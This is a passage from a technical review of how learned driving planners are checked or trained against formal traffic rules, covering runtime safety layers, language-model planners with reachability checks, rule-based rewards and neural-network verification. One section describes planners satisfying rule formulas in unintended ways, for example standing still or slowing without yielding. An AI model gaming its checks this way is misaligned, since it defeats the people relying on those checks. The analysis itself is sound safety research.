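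The 24 test scenarios ran in a simulator that supplied the true positions of all vehicles. The tests show that such a check can run on automotive hardware, but they give little evidence of how it would perform with real sensors. The formal guarantee is that the generated code follows the formalized rules. It does not cover the risk assessment or the emergency manoeuvres.

If the network never proposes a good plan, rejecting its plans cannot get a stationary car moving again. *AutoAgent0* (2026) therefore adds a recovery planner, which generates and revises new trajectories when none of the network's proposals passes. A rule-based verifier checks the recovery trajectories too, and additional perception tools give the verifier evidence about the scene.

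Some recent systems use a neural network as the checker. *DriveVer* (2026) trains one to evaluate an end-to-end planner's trajectories while the car is driving. This may catch many bad plans, but the checker's approval doesn't prove a plan safe, because its errors are as hard to rule out as the planner's. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) monitors whether the trajectory matches the driving model's own description of the manoeuvre. This can catch a trajectory that continues when the model has described a stop, but a dangerous plan with an accurate description would pass.

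### Letting the planner choose only from verified actions

The program can also remove unsafe options before the planner chooses. Researchers do this in reinforcement learning, where a network called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to prefer those that earn more. Ordinarily the agent has to cause crashes, at least in simulation, to learn to avoid them. In provably safe reinforcement learning, the agent can try only actions that have passed a safety check.

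*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a lane-changing agent that works in this way:

1. The program uses set-based prediction to compute every area that the surrounding vehicles could occupy.
2. It checks whether each lane change would take the ego vehicle into one of these areas.
3. It blocks the unsafe lane changes, and the agent chooses from the remaining actions.
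4. If no safe action remains, an adaptive cruise control takes over.

An agent might have a 50 per cent probability of changing to the left lane, 30 per cent of staying in its lane and 20 per cent of changing to the right. If the left lane is unsafe, the program sets that probability to zero and rescales the others, so the agent stays with a probability of 60 per cent and moves right with 40 per cent. The agent can learn from the outcome as usual, because it chose the action itself.

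The guarantee is the same conditional one as for a safety layer, but it also covers training. It holds only if the cruise control is safe in every situation where it might take over and engineers keep the check in the finished car. The check is still needed after training because an agent that has never experienced the consequences of a blocked action has had no reason to learn to avoid it.

A check can instead block listed manoeuvres, without using predicted areas. In experiments on CommonRoad's motorway-merging benchmarks, the program blocked manoeuvres such as overtaking on the right and cutting off faster traffic, and the agent learned faster. This restriction ensures that the agent avoids the listed manoeuvres, but not that it avoids collisions. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* also points out that most driving studies use fixed restrictions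 that ignore the car's current state.

### A language model proposes, reachability analysis checks

SanDRA, which Lin and colleagues published in 2025, applies this approach to a large language model. A program first describes the scene in words, including the lanes, the weather, and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The model ranks three pairs of actions, each with one action for speed (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) and one for lane (stay, left or right).

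The program translates each pair into temporal logic. "Accelerate and stay in the lane", for example, becomes:

G ( acceleration > 0.2 m/s² ) ∧ G ( in the current lane )

The safety layer adds the German rules R-G1 to R-G3 on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed. It then computes the states the car can reach while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding the areas that other vehicles might occupy. If no state remains at some time step, it rejects the candidate pair and tries the next. If all three pairs fail, or the model answers too late, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

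In one example, a car was travelling at 7.7 m/s toward an intersection with traffic lights, and the user had told it to "drive faster". GPT-4o ranked accelerating into the right-hand lane as the best option and moving there at constant speed as the second best. Both led to a collision with the vehicle ahead within the 2.5 seconds the program examined. Decelerating in the current lane passed the collision check but failed the combined check of collisions and traffic rules, because the car could not restore the safe distance without braking harder than R-G2 allows. The car therefore needed its fail-safe trajectory.

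The researchers also tested SanDRA in a motorway simulator, with 30 runs in each of three settings. They compared it with DiLu, an earlier system in which another language model call is the safety check. These are the results for the hardest setting, dense traffic on four lanes:

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or rule violation (of 30) | Share of steps with fail-safe braking | Distance in completed runs |
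|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | – | 94.8 m |
| SanDRA, most likely prediction | 73.3% | 10.9 | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| SanDRA, most likely prediction and traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 100% | 14.1 | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

With the most likely prediction, the program assumed that other vehicles would keep their speed. One run with this prediction ended in a collision, although the program also checked the traffic rules and braked often. Lin and colleagues explain that braking can fail once the car has no safe action left. No run with set-based prediction ended in a collision in any of the three settings. Those 90 runs used only ten different starting situations per setting, so the proof is better evidence of safety than the success rate.

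Adding the traffic rules reduced the distance the car travelled by about a fifth, largely because the simulator often started the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so the car had to brake first. Even with set-based prediction and the traffic rules, the car obeyed all three rules in only about 21 of 30 steps. On average, it kept the safe distance in 27.7 steps but obeyed the rule against unnecessary braking in only 23.9. Lin and colleagues explain that set-based prediction keeps larger gaps between vehicles, which often leads to unnecessary braking.

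The check took 0.033 seconds on average, whereas GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer and a smaller local model took 0.67 seconds. At 15 m/s, a car travels 83 metres while it waits for GPT-4o. Checking all 12 possible action pairs took longer than checking the model's three suggestions, but less time than the model needed to answer. The safety therefore comes from the check, and the language model only helps choose among safe actions. GPT-4o is old by 2026 standards, and a newer model might choose better, but the proof does not depend on how well the model chooses.

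SanDRA offers a conditional proof. In the simulator, the set-based check covered only 1.6 seconds, and the fail-safe trajectory has to provide safety after that. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvres, so SanDRA used stronger braking instead. The reachable set is an over-approximation, so the planner still has to find an actual trajectory inside it. The guarantee is weaker for traffic rules than for collisions because the rule check relies on the most likely prediction.

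### Choosing between two planners

Instead of correcting one planner, a program can collect proposals from several. Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, combine the rule-based planner PDM-Closed with FlowDrive*, a learned planner with some added rules. At each time step, the program does the following:

1. It takes one trajectory from each planner.
2. It predicts the other road users at constant speed and rejects a trajectory if the ego vehicle would cause a collision within two seconds.
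3. It scores the remaining trajectories for safety, progress and comfort and picks the better one.
4. If it has rejected both, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s².

The researchers tested this on 1,118 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. The other vehicles in the simulations reacted to the ego vehicle. A collision is at-fault if the ego vehicle is responsible for it under the benchmark's rules.

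| Configuration | At-fault collisions | Overall score (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed with its own safety check | 25 | 92.18 |
| FlowDrive* with its own safety check | 25 | 92.96 |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | 92.82 |
| PDM-Closed with the shared check | 17 | 92.37 |
| FlowDrive* with the shared check | 15 | 93.37 |
| Both planners with the shared check | 16 | 94.18 |

The whole reduction in collisions came from verification. With the shared check, a single planner avoided collisions about as well as both together, and the small differences are probably chance. Choosing between planners raised the driving score instead. The shared check is stricter than the planners' own checks, which operated only below 5 m/s and braked half as hard, so centralizing the check does not by itself explain the fall in collisions from 25 to 16.

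Le Large and colleagues examined the remaining 16 collisions. Five scenarios started in or just before an unavoidable collision, five contained false or unstable detections, and two involved collisions that the benchmark wrongly attributed to the ego vehicle. The other four came from the constant-speed prediction and noisy perception data.

The constant-speed prediction is also why Mosaic offers an empirical gain but no proof. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 10 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the planners propose holding speed, the check does not predict a collision within its two-second horizon until 0.55 seconds after the braking starts, when the front car is 4.4 m/s slower. The ego vehicle then also brakes at 8 m/s², but it has already travelled 13.7 metres, more than the original gap, and hits the front car. A set-based verifier allows for the braking in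 advance, so it would have the ego vehicle start braking within 0.4 seconds.

The emergency stop also has no check of its own. From 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² travels about 12 metres before it stops. If it brakes in a straight line on a bend with a 50-metre radius, it ends up about 1.4 metres off the path of its lane.

Using two different planners also gives less protection than it would if their failures were independent. PDM-Closed failed the check in 0.45 per cent of the 166,806 time steps and FlowDrive*, the learned planner, in 0.37 per cent. Independent failures would coincide in about three steps, but both planners failed together in 197. PDM-Closed therefore failed in about a third of the steps where FlowDrive* did, presumably because the same situations are difficult for both.

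Mosaic adds little computing time. It took 2.0 seconds per scenario, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive* alone. Each scenario has about 150 time steps, so Mosaic took around 13 milliseconds per step.

### A guard on steering, throttle and brake

A safety layer can also correct the network's final commands. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds such a layer to TFv6, an end-to-end network that drives from camera, lidar and radar data, without retraining the network.

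Four of the guard's five rules limit throttle and braking in response to an obstacle on the planned path, the speed limit, a red light or a pedestrian. The fifth limits steering at high speed. For most rules, the guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time, v<sub>stop</sub> = √(2ad), where a is the braking deceleration and d is the available distance.

If a red light is 20 metres away and the car can brake at 4 m/s², v<sub>stop</sub> is 12.6 m/s. A car driving at 14 m/s is therefore too fast, and the rule turns the excess into a braking command between 0 and −1, such as −0.27. If the network outputs a throttle of 0.3, the guard replaces it with −0.27 and does not change the steering. When several rules apply, the strictest one determines the command. When the network's command satisfies all the rules, the guard changes nothing.

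The evaluation used Fail2Drive, a set of 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Each pair stages the same hazard on the same road, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones.

| Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar routes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success on unfamiliar routes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
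| Routes with a collision with the surroundings | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard improved driving where the network was weakest, but on another benchmark, whose scenarios the network already handled well, success fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. The guard can only reduce speed or restrict steering, so each avoided collision delays the car. In one scene, the planner steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only keep the car stopped until time ran out.

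These gains are empirical. The researchers took the results without the guard from a public leaderboard and measured the guarded network themselves, so some of the difference may come from the separate runs. They call the corrections "safe by construction", provided the hazard is perceived correctly, but the guard does not compute every possible movement of other road users or verify a fallback trajectory. It also checks a smaller area when the network's planned path leads around an obstacle, which avoids needless stops but makes the check depend on the quality of that path.

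### Checking paths against a list of stated facts

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar et al., 2026) tests whether a vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, can supply the facts for a check. Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner used without retraining, proposes 32 paths covering the next four seconds. The vision-language model writes a structured list of facts, such as the colour of the traffic light, the distance to the stop line and the gap to the vehicle ahead.

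A program removes every path that contradicts the list, for instance by crossing the stop line at a red light or coming within half a metre of a listed road user. The planner then selects its highest-ranked remaining path. If none remain, the car follows the planner's original choice, even though that path failed the check.

On a set of difficult scenes, the check raised the score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. To test whether the facts caused this gain, the researchers also changed the path in the same frames without using any facts. The check scored 2.0 points higher than this control, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2, so the facts may have contributed nothing. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the advantage was 3.6 points and clearly above zero.

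The facts were often wrong. The simulator confirmed the stated reason for only 40 per cent of the 1,221 changes. On real images, the model missed about a third of the red lights and in one case in five described the road as clear when the car had to stop. When the model misses a fact, the car drives the path it would have driven anyway. A later round of training made some facts more accurate, but the gain from the check fell to 1.2 points.

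The fact check therefore offers neither a proof nor a firmly established gain. Its advantage is that it records a reason for every intervention, which an auditor can compare with the map. Two learned components that received the same facts as input provided no such record, and the facts did not improve their driving. The vision-language model ran in advance rather than during the drive, so the study does not show that a car could run it in time.

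### When the planner and the checker share their perception

The verifier needs a list of detected objects, which not every end-to-end network produces. Many do produce one as an intermediate output because it helps with training and debugging, and using that list is the easiest way to supply the verifier.

However, the checker then repeats the network's mistakes. If the network does not detect a lorry lying across the road, the planner drives towards it and the checker approves the plan.

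Suppose the network overlooks a relevant obstacle in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the checker's separate perception system does so equally often. If the two fail independently, both miss the same obstacle in 1 of 100 million encounters. If the checker instead uses the network's own detections, both miss it in 1 of 10,000. Partial independence helps much less than full independence. If 5 per cent of the network's misses have a cause that also makes the checker miss the obstacle, such as a low sun, both miss it in at least 1 of 200,000 encounters, 500 times as often as under full independence.

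The systems above differ in how much their safety layers share with the planner. SanDRA and Mosaic take the list of objects as given. Jain and colleagues' vision-language model is separate from the planner, but both use the front camera. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard uses the network's detections but also checks the radar data directly, without needing to classify objects. In one test scene, the network mistook a painted wall for open road, and the radar check stopped the car. However, the network uses the same radar, so a defective sensor would affect both.

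*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) deals with unreliable perception by verifying a safety filter only in the region where the researchers expect the robot's inference about its surroundings to be reliable. In a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian, this filter was less restrictive than a standard conformal method and rejected fewer plans. Outside the verified region, the robot needs another way to stay safe.

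### The cost of a separate channel

The price of additional sensors and computing depends on the car, but any checker that reacts to an obstacle in either of two channels also reacts to the false alarms of both. If each channel reports a non-existent obstacle once in ten hours, at different times, the car brakes unnecessarily every five hours on average. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reduce this problem by ignoring radar objects that are not near the planned path.

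A simple channel also gives the verifier less information. Set-based prediction keeps the predicted areas small by assuming that road users obey the traffic rules. To apply those rules, it needs each object's type, such as car or pedestrian, its lane and who has priority. If the channel reports only a solid object and its speed, the verifier has to rely on physical limits alone, and the car could hardly ever pass an oncoming vehicle. Radar also cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so checking the red-light rule still requires a camera.

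Engineers can therefore build a cheap separate channel that keeps the car from driving into solid objects, or an expensive one that repeats most of the perception system. Only the expensive one supports the full proof of legal safety.

### Safety layers in production cars

Manufacturers already combine learned and conventional planning. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) reports that on real roads, learned methods mostly handle higher-level tasks such as choosing a manoeuvre, while conventional methods compute the trajectory and serve as a safety layer. SanDRA divides the work similarly, but a conventional planner is not necessarily verified.

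End-to-end systems give the network a larger role. NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA as a dual-stack architecture, in which an end-to-end network does the core driving and a parallel classical stack adds "redundancy and safety guardrails". NVIDIA claims redundancy across sensing, planning and execution, and calls the resulting systems predictable and verifiable. It describes the new S-Class, which also combines end-to-end AI with classical stacks, as "L4-ready". Level 4 means that a car drives itself without human supervision within a defined area, and "L4-ready" does not mean that the S-Class already does so.

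These claims could describe systems with very different levels of assurance. "Guardrails" could mean a set-based verifier with a proven fallback or a short collision check like Mosaic's. Redundant sensing could mean separate sensors or two programs that read the same camera. The CLA also earned a top award from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and NVIDIA attributes the award partly to the car's active safety features. The award is evidence that the car performs well in standard tests, but it doesn't show that every plan is proven safe.

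Independent researchers have little information for judging a manufacturer's safety layer. They would need to know what it assumes about other road users, which sensors it reads, how often it overrides the network, and how often both miss the same object. Guan and colleagues left purely proprietary systems out of their survey when the technical details were insufficient for a comparison, and they list runtime safety assurance among the field's open challenges.

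## What does training a planner on formal traffic rules achieve?

A safety layer corrects a learned planner's mistakes while the car is driving. Developers can also train the planner on the formalized rules to try to make those mistakes rarer.

Most learned planners start by imitation, where training adjusts the network until its trajectories lie close to those of a human or other expert driver. Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* that this objective does not explicitly separate safe plans from plans that cause a collision. If a driver passes a parked car with 80 centimetres to spare, plans one metre to the left and one metre to the right of the driver's path receive the same penalty, although the second hits the car. Imitation also copies bad habits. More than a third of the vehicles in the highD recordings broke the German safe-distance rule,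 and a planner trained to copy them will follow too closely.

### From a formula to a training signal

To train a network, a program scores each plan, calculates how the score changes with each weight (the gradient), and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the score. Robustness, the margin by which a plan satisfies or violates an STL formula, seems suitable as the score, but it consists of minima and maxima, and the gradient of a minimum reflects only one of its inputs.

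Suppose two cars drive at 30 m/s, so R-G1 requires a gap of at least 11.1 metres. A plan with gaps of 10.3, 10.1 and 10.2 metres at its three time steps breaks the rule at every step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.8 m | −1.0 m | −0.9 m | |
| Share of the gradient, exact minimum | 0% | 100% | 0% | −1.0 m |
| Share of the gradient, smooth minimum with k = 10 | 9% | 67% | 24% | −1.04 m |
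| Share of the gradient, smooth minimum with k = 1 | 30% | 37% | 33% | −2.0 m |

With the exact minimum, only step 2 provides a training signal. Training widens the gap at step 2 until another step becomes the worst, then switches to that step. If the network outputs accelerations instead of positions, the signal also reaches the accelerations before step 2, but never those after it.

The smooth minimum of the margins m<sub>1</sub> to m<sub>3</sub> is

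−(1/k) · ln( e<sup>−k·m<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>−k·m<sub>2</sub></sup> + e<sup>−k·m<sub>3</sub></sup> )

The constant k sets how closely the result follows the exact minimum. A small k spreads the signal over all three steps but distorts the value. For example, a second plan with margins of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 metres obeys the rule throughout. With k = 10, its smooth robustness is 0.47, close to the exact 0.5. With k = 1, it is −0.47, so the plan appears to break the rule. The error can reach ln(n)/k for n time steps. For k = 1, that is 1.1 metres over three steps and 3.9 metres over fifty.

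This error only causes false alarms, because the smooth minimum always lies below the exact one. The smooth maximum, which replaces "or" and "eventually", lies above the exact one, so it can hide violations. R-G1 contains an "or", since "if A, then B" means "not A, or B". If the two alternatives have values of −0.2 and −0.3, the plan satisfies neither, but the smooth maximum with k = 1 is +0.44. Training would then treat the violated rule as satisfied.

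Researchers have tried other alternatives to the minimum. An early example from control research, *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), averages margins. An average alone cannot show compliance, because margins of −1, 3 and 3 have a positive average despite the violation. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) trains a diffusion planner with a penalty for each rule. The penalty stays near zero while the plan obeys the rule and grows with roughly the square of the violation. For collisions, the paper divides the violation by 0.5 metres before squaring it, so a plan that comes 25 centimetres too close gets a penalty of about 0.25, and one that comes a metre too close gets about 4.

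### Estimating whether the plan will still comply

Smoothing the operators does not help if the underlying predicates have poor robustness values. The usual robustness of "in the same lane" uses only the vehicles' positions, so a neighbouring car drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane gets the same value as one staying parallel at the same distance. Engineers also divide the distance by a constant large enough for vehicles many lanes apart, which pushes nearly all ordinary values close to zero.

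*Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) avoids both problems with model predictive robustness. This measure, later used to rank possible repairs to a plan, estimates how likely a predicate is to stay true or false. Across 1,000 random situations, on a scale from −1 to 1, the values for "in the same lane" spanned 0.47 with the old measure and 1.96 with the new one. A Gaussian process estimates the new values in less than 5 milliseconds per predicate. It is smooth almost everywhere, so it provides a usable gradient.

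The researchers added robustness for rules R-G1 through R-G3 to the cost function of a conventional sampling planner and ran it on 100 highD scenes. With the new robustness measure, 88.23 per cent of the plans were more robust than the human driver's path, against 53.95 per cent with the old one. In an example scene, the planner braked harder with the old measure. But each percentage was calculated with its own measure, so the difference does not show how many more plans obeyed the rules.

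### Rewards from a rule monitor

Reinforcement learning avoids the gradient problem because it does not differentiate the formula. A rule monitor only has to return a reward for each action the planner tries. Researchers had built such rewards from simple LTL rules by 2024, for example in *Let Hybrid A* Path Planner Obey Traffic Rules* (2024).

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, apply the idea to a network that takes a camera image and text and outputs throttle and steering. They first train it to imitate an automated expert in CARLA, the driving simulator. The second stage uses three checks based on the UK Highway Code, for safe speed, following distance and priority for pedestrians and cyclists:

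1. A separate vision-language model, which stays unchanged, answers yes-or-no questions about the image, such as whether the road is wet.
2. The planner proposes four slightly different commands for the same image.
3. A simple vehicle model calculates where each command would take the car.
4. Each rule that applies gives +1 if the command satisfies it and −1 if not. The reward is the average plus a small bonus for satisfied rules, minus the squared difference from the expert's command.
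5. Training makes commands with above-average rewards more likely.

The method works for rules about a single moment. At a stop sign, however, crossing the line deserves a reward only if the car stopped first, and the current image does not show whether it did. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of a car that earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches its destination and has stopped where it should. A reward machine is an automaton that records this progress, much like the automata that Lercher and Althoff use to remove rule-breaking states. The planner receives the automaton's state as an additional input, so it can distinguish a car that has not yet stopped from one that has completed the stop. Developers can also reward each step towards a completed stop, which gives the planner feedback long before the journey ends.

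In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) use a reward to account for what happens after the plan ends. Their planner is a conventional program that samples many two-second trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. If the car is overtaking a long lorry when a no-overtaking sign comes into view, every plan may comply with the rule until the car is too close to the sign to get back into the right-hand lane. They therefore train a neural network, called a critic, to predict the total future reward from any position, with robustness as the reward. Adding this prediction to the planner's cost function favours positions from which the car is likely to keep obeying the rule.

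### What the experiments found

Dagda and colleagues tested their planner on about 3,600 CARLA images not used in training. The best of three training variants reduced the overall violation rate from 7.07 to 2.41 per cent. Results vary widely between rules. In the table, a score of 1 means the planner always satisfied the rule when it applied, and −1 means it never did.

| Check | After imitation | After rule training |
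|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | about 0.80 |
| Priority of pedestrians and cyclists | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The imitation-trained planner passed 92.9 per cent of checks overall but failed every priority check, so the overall pass rate can be high even when a planner fails completely on the rule that protects pedestrians. Rule training also improved on the expert. On icy roads, the planner kept to a safe speed in only 43.6 per cent of cases after imitation training, because the expert did not always do so, but in all cases after rule training.

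Following distance hardly improved. A score of 0.80 means the planner still broke the rule in about one frame in ten. The researchers explain that the required gap changes constantly with the speed of the car ahead, the lights and the road surface, whereas yielding needs one recognisable reaction.

The planner also became more cautious. When driving straight, the best variant braked in 38.7 per cent of cases and accelerated in 4 per cent, compared with about 30 and about 10 per cent for the other two. The reward includes nothing for comfort or for reaching the destination. The planner was tested only on recorded images, so the effect on journey time is unknown.

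Huang and colleagues trained on 100 highD scenes and added no-overtaking signs because the recordings contain none. Their critic's value began to fall about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for robustness alone. At 25 m/s, the difference gives the car 0.8 seconds more to move over. Part of this gain may come from the critic's longer range, since it could detect signs 100 metres away and the baseline only 50. For R-I2, which forbids driving faster than traffic to the left, the predictions stayed unstable. They report training curves and maps of the critic's values, but no violation rates.

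Diffusion planners allow a different use of the formula. Such a network starts with a random trajectory and refines it in many steps, and a program can nudge each step in the direction that raises robustness. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) combines rule-based training data with this guidance. In closed-loop simulation, where each decision affects the next scene, the comparison with a simpler generative network looks like this:

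| Measure | Simpler network | Diffusion with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Rule compliance | 7.6% | 76.3% |
| Progress | 71.4 | 88.6 |
| Collision rate | 38.5% | 7.7% |
| Computing time | 0.019 s | 0.379 s |

Here, following the rules did not reduce progress. But the collision rates could come from a test of as few as 13 runs, with five collisions at the higher rate and one at the lower, and almost a quarter of the results still broke the rules. The computing time is also too long for a car that replans several times a second.

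### What a lower violation rate leaves open

A planner that breaks a rule in 2.41 per cent of its plans would do so about once every four seconds if it replanned ten times a second and the violations were evenly spread. Dagda and colleagues chose test scenes in which the rules applied often, so violations would probably be rarer in everyday driving, but no number of such tests can prove that the next plan complies.

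Dagda and colleagues used the same rule check to train the planner and to score it. If the vision-language model overlooks a pedestrian, the check does not apply the priority rule to that image, and neither the reward nor the final score reflects the mistake. The training and test scenes also came from the same simulator, so the result does not show how the planner would perform on real streets.

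A training signal combines everything into one number, so someone has to decide how much each rule counts relative to the others. Huang and colleagues rank safe distance above the no-overtaking sign, and the sign above R-I2. In a rulebook, no gain on a lower rule can make up for a loss on a higher one, but their method trains a separate critic for each rule, and a planner that combines the critics needs weights. Within each training run, robustness has a weight of 10 and progress a weight of 8, so 1.25 points of progress make up for one lost point of robustness. Huang and colleagues added the progress reward because the critic's predictions otherwise fell as the car approached its destination, where less time remained to collect rewards.

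Benchmarks contain the same kind of choice. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) lists the weights in the nuPlan score as 5 each for keeping a safe time to collision and making progress, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A planner trained to maximise this score would lose at most a quarter of it by ignoring the speed limit, and might recover some of that by arriving sooner. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) deliberately sets a small penalty for leaving the road, so that the agent can do so when the situation requires it. A lawyer who reads only the formulas would not notice either choice.

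A planner may also satisfy a formula in ways its designers did not intend. For example, a car that stands still never violates a minimum gap to the car ahead that depends on its speed. The German stop-sign formula works only if each scene contains a single intersection, so a planner trained on routes with two stop signs could learn to stop only at the first. Dagda and colleagues' priority check tests whether the car begins to slow down, so a planner could pass it without letting the pedestrian cross.

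A planner can also obey the rule and still drive poorly. In *TrafficSignBench* (2026), a planner fine-tuned on 29 types of traffic-sign scenario obeyed the sign in 96.6 per cent of 5,800 simulated drives, but only 71.9 per cent of the drives succeeded overall. For one sign, the planner complied every time, yet 37.5 per cent of the drives ended in a collision and 28.5 per cent off the road. Violations were concentrated at crosswalks and roundabouts, where compliance was only about 81 per cent.

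Hu and colleagues note that real driving data are incomplete and unevenly distributed, so there is no theoretical basis for expecting a network to do equally well in traffic unlike its training data. The rules can also change. An engineer who takes a verifier from Germany to China can replace the safe-distance calculation, but a planner trained on the German rule has that distance encoded across its weights and must be retrained. *Shift & Drift* (2026) is one benchmark that tests planners in conditions they were not trained for. Its score covers road boundaries, driving direction, speed limits and collisions, a much narrower set of rules than the German formulas.

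### Does training reduce interventions?

In theory, training and checking complement each other. The check supplies the guarantee, and the training makes the planner propose plans that pass, so the car needs its fail-safe trajectory less often. The planner also has to recover from fewer emergency stops, which are rare in its training data.

Dagda and colleagues' figures support this only in part. A monitor with the same three checks would reject about a third as many plans after rule training as before. But violations of the following-distance rule, the one closest to what a collision verifier checks, fell only by about a fifth, so a safety layer that enforces the gap would still intervene often. The extra braking also means that some of the caution moves from the safety layer into the planner, and passengers feel the braking either way.

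Training helps most if it uses the verifier's assumptions. A planner trained on the most likely behaviour of others will keep proposing plans that a set-based verifier rejects, just as the simulated car drove normally towards a hill crest until its verifier forced an emergency stop. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to run the same planner behind the same verified layer before and after rule training, and compare the number of interventions and the travel time. Dagda and colleagues tested their planner without a safety layer, and Huang and colleagues did not count interventions.

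The check would still be needed even if training led to fewer interventions. The Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation, collided in 68 scenarios of a standard nuPlan test set, about 7 per cent. Even if training prevented nine in ten of these collisions, about seven would remain, and nobody could predict which scenarios they would occur in.

Abouelazm and colleagues offer one way to connect the two. Their network assigns a cost to each of many trajectories the car could actually drive. While the car is driving, an external traffic-rule monitor can raise the cost of a rule-breaking trajectory to the maximum without retraining the network, so a new rule takes effect immediately. But the planner then blends the controls of several low-cost trajectories into a new one and does not score the result, so the trajectory the car would follow still needs its own check.

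## Can the learned planner's own network be verified?

A safety layer checks one plan in one situation and ignores how the planner produced it. Researchers in neural-network verification try to prove that the network itself has some property for every input in a set. If they could prove that a planner never accelerates towards a red light, the safety layer would never have to reject a plan for doing so. They could also finish the proof before the car went on sale.

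A verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds an input that violates it, or stops without an answer. Developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020 on shared test problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules, under which a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

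### Pushing a range through a network

Many of the networks in these proofs consist of ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace negative results with zero. Suppose a tiny network controls the brakes. Its input x is the car's speed minus its target speed, in m/s. It has two neurons, a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x − 1), and it brakes at a − b m/s².

| x | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
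|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Braking (a − b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The engineers want to prove that the network never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² for any x from −2 to 2. The simplest method computes a range for each neuron. Here a lies between 0 and 3 and b between 0 and 1, so the braking is at most 3 − 0 = 3 m/s². This bound is too loose to prove the condition because it combines a = 3, which requires x = 2, with b = 0, which requires x ≤ 1.

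Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by keeping track of how each neuron depends on x. It bounds each neuron's output between two straight lines. For x from −2 to 2, a is at most 0.75x + 1.5, and b is at least 0.75x − 0.75. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels x and leaves 2.25, so the braking command never exceeds 2.25 m/s². The true maximum is 2 m/s².

The lower line for b could have any slope from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 or 1 would give 3 again, so verification tools search for good slopes. They can also split the input range, here at 0. For x below 0, b is always 0 and a is at most 1. For x above 0, a is exactly x + 1 and b is at least x − 1, so the braking is at most 2, which is the exact maximum.

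### Why the bounds loosen

The two neurons in the example raised the bound 0.25 above the true maximum. A wider layer has more neurons that can add such errors, and in a deeper network, later layers start from ranges that are already too wide. If a neuron in the next layer computed ReLU(braking − 2.1), its true output would always be 0, but the verifier would have to allow values up to 0.15. In Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher's *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of neurons.

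Splitting removes the errors but can become very slow. Every ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2<sup>300</sup> (about 10<sup>90</sup>) combinations. The tools must rule out most of these without examining them one by one.

Closed-loop driving makes the problem harder because the network's command changes the car's position and speed, which determine the next input. Verifying 100 control steps is therefore like verifying a network 100 times as deep. This is why, according to Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, verification tools scale only to controllers with a few hundred neurons, whereas generative planners often have millions. When they tried to directly verify a planner with three layers of 256 neurons, the computed reachable set grew without limit, although the simulated trajectories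 stayed close together.

The competition includes much larger networks, up to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But the classifier runs only once for each image, and some of the test problems change just a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are also difficult to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes transformer test networks with only two or three layers, which classify about 60 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

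### Which images show a red light?

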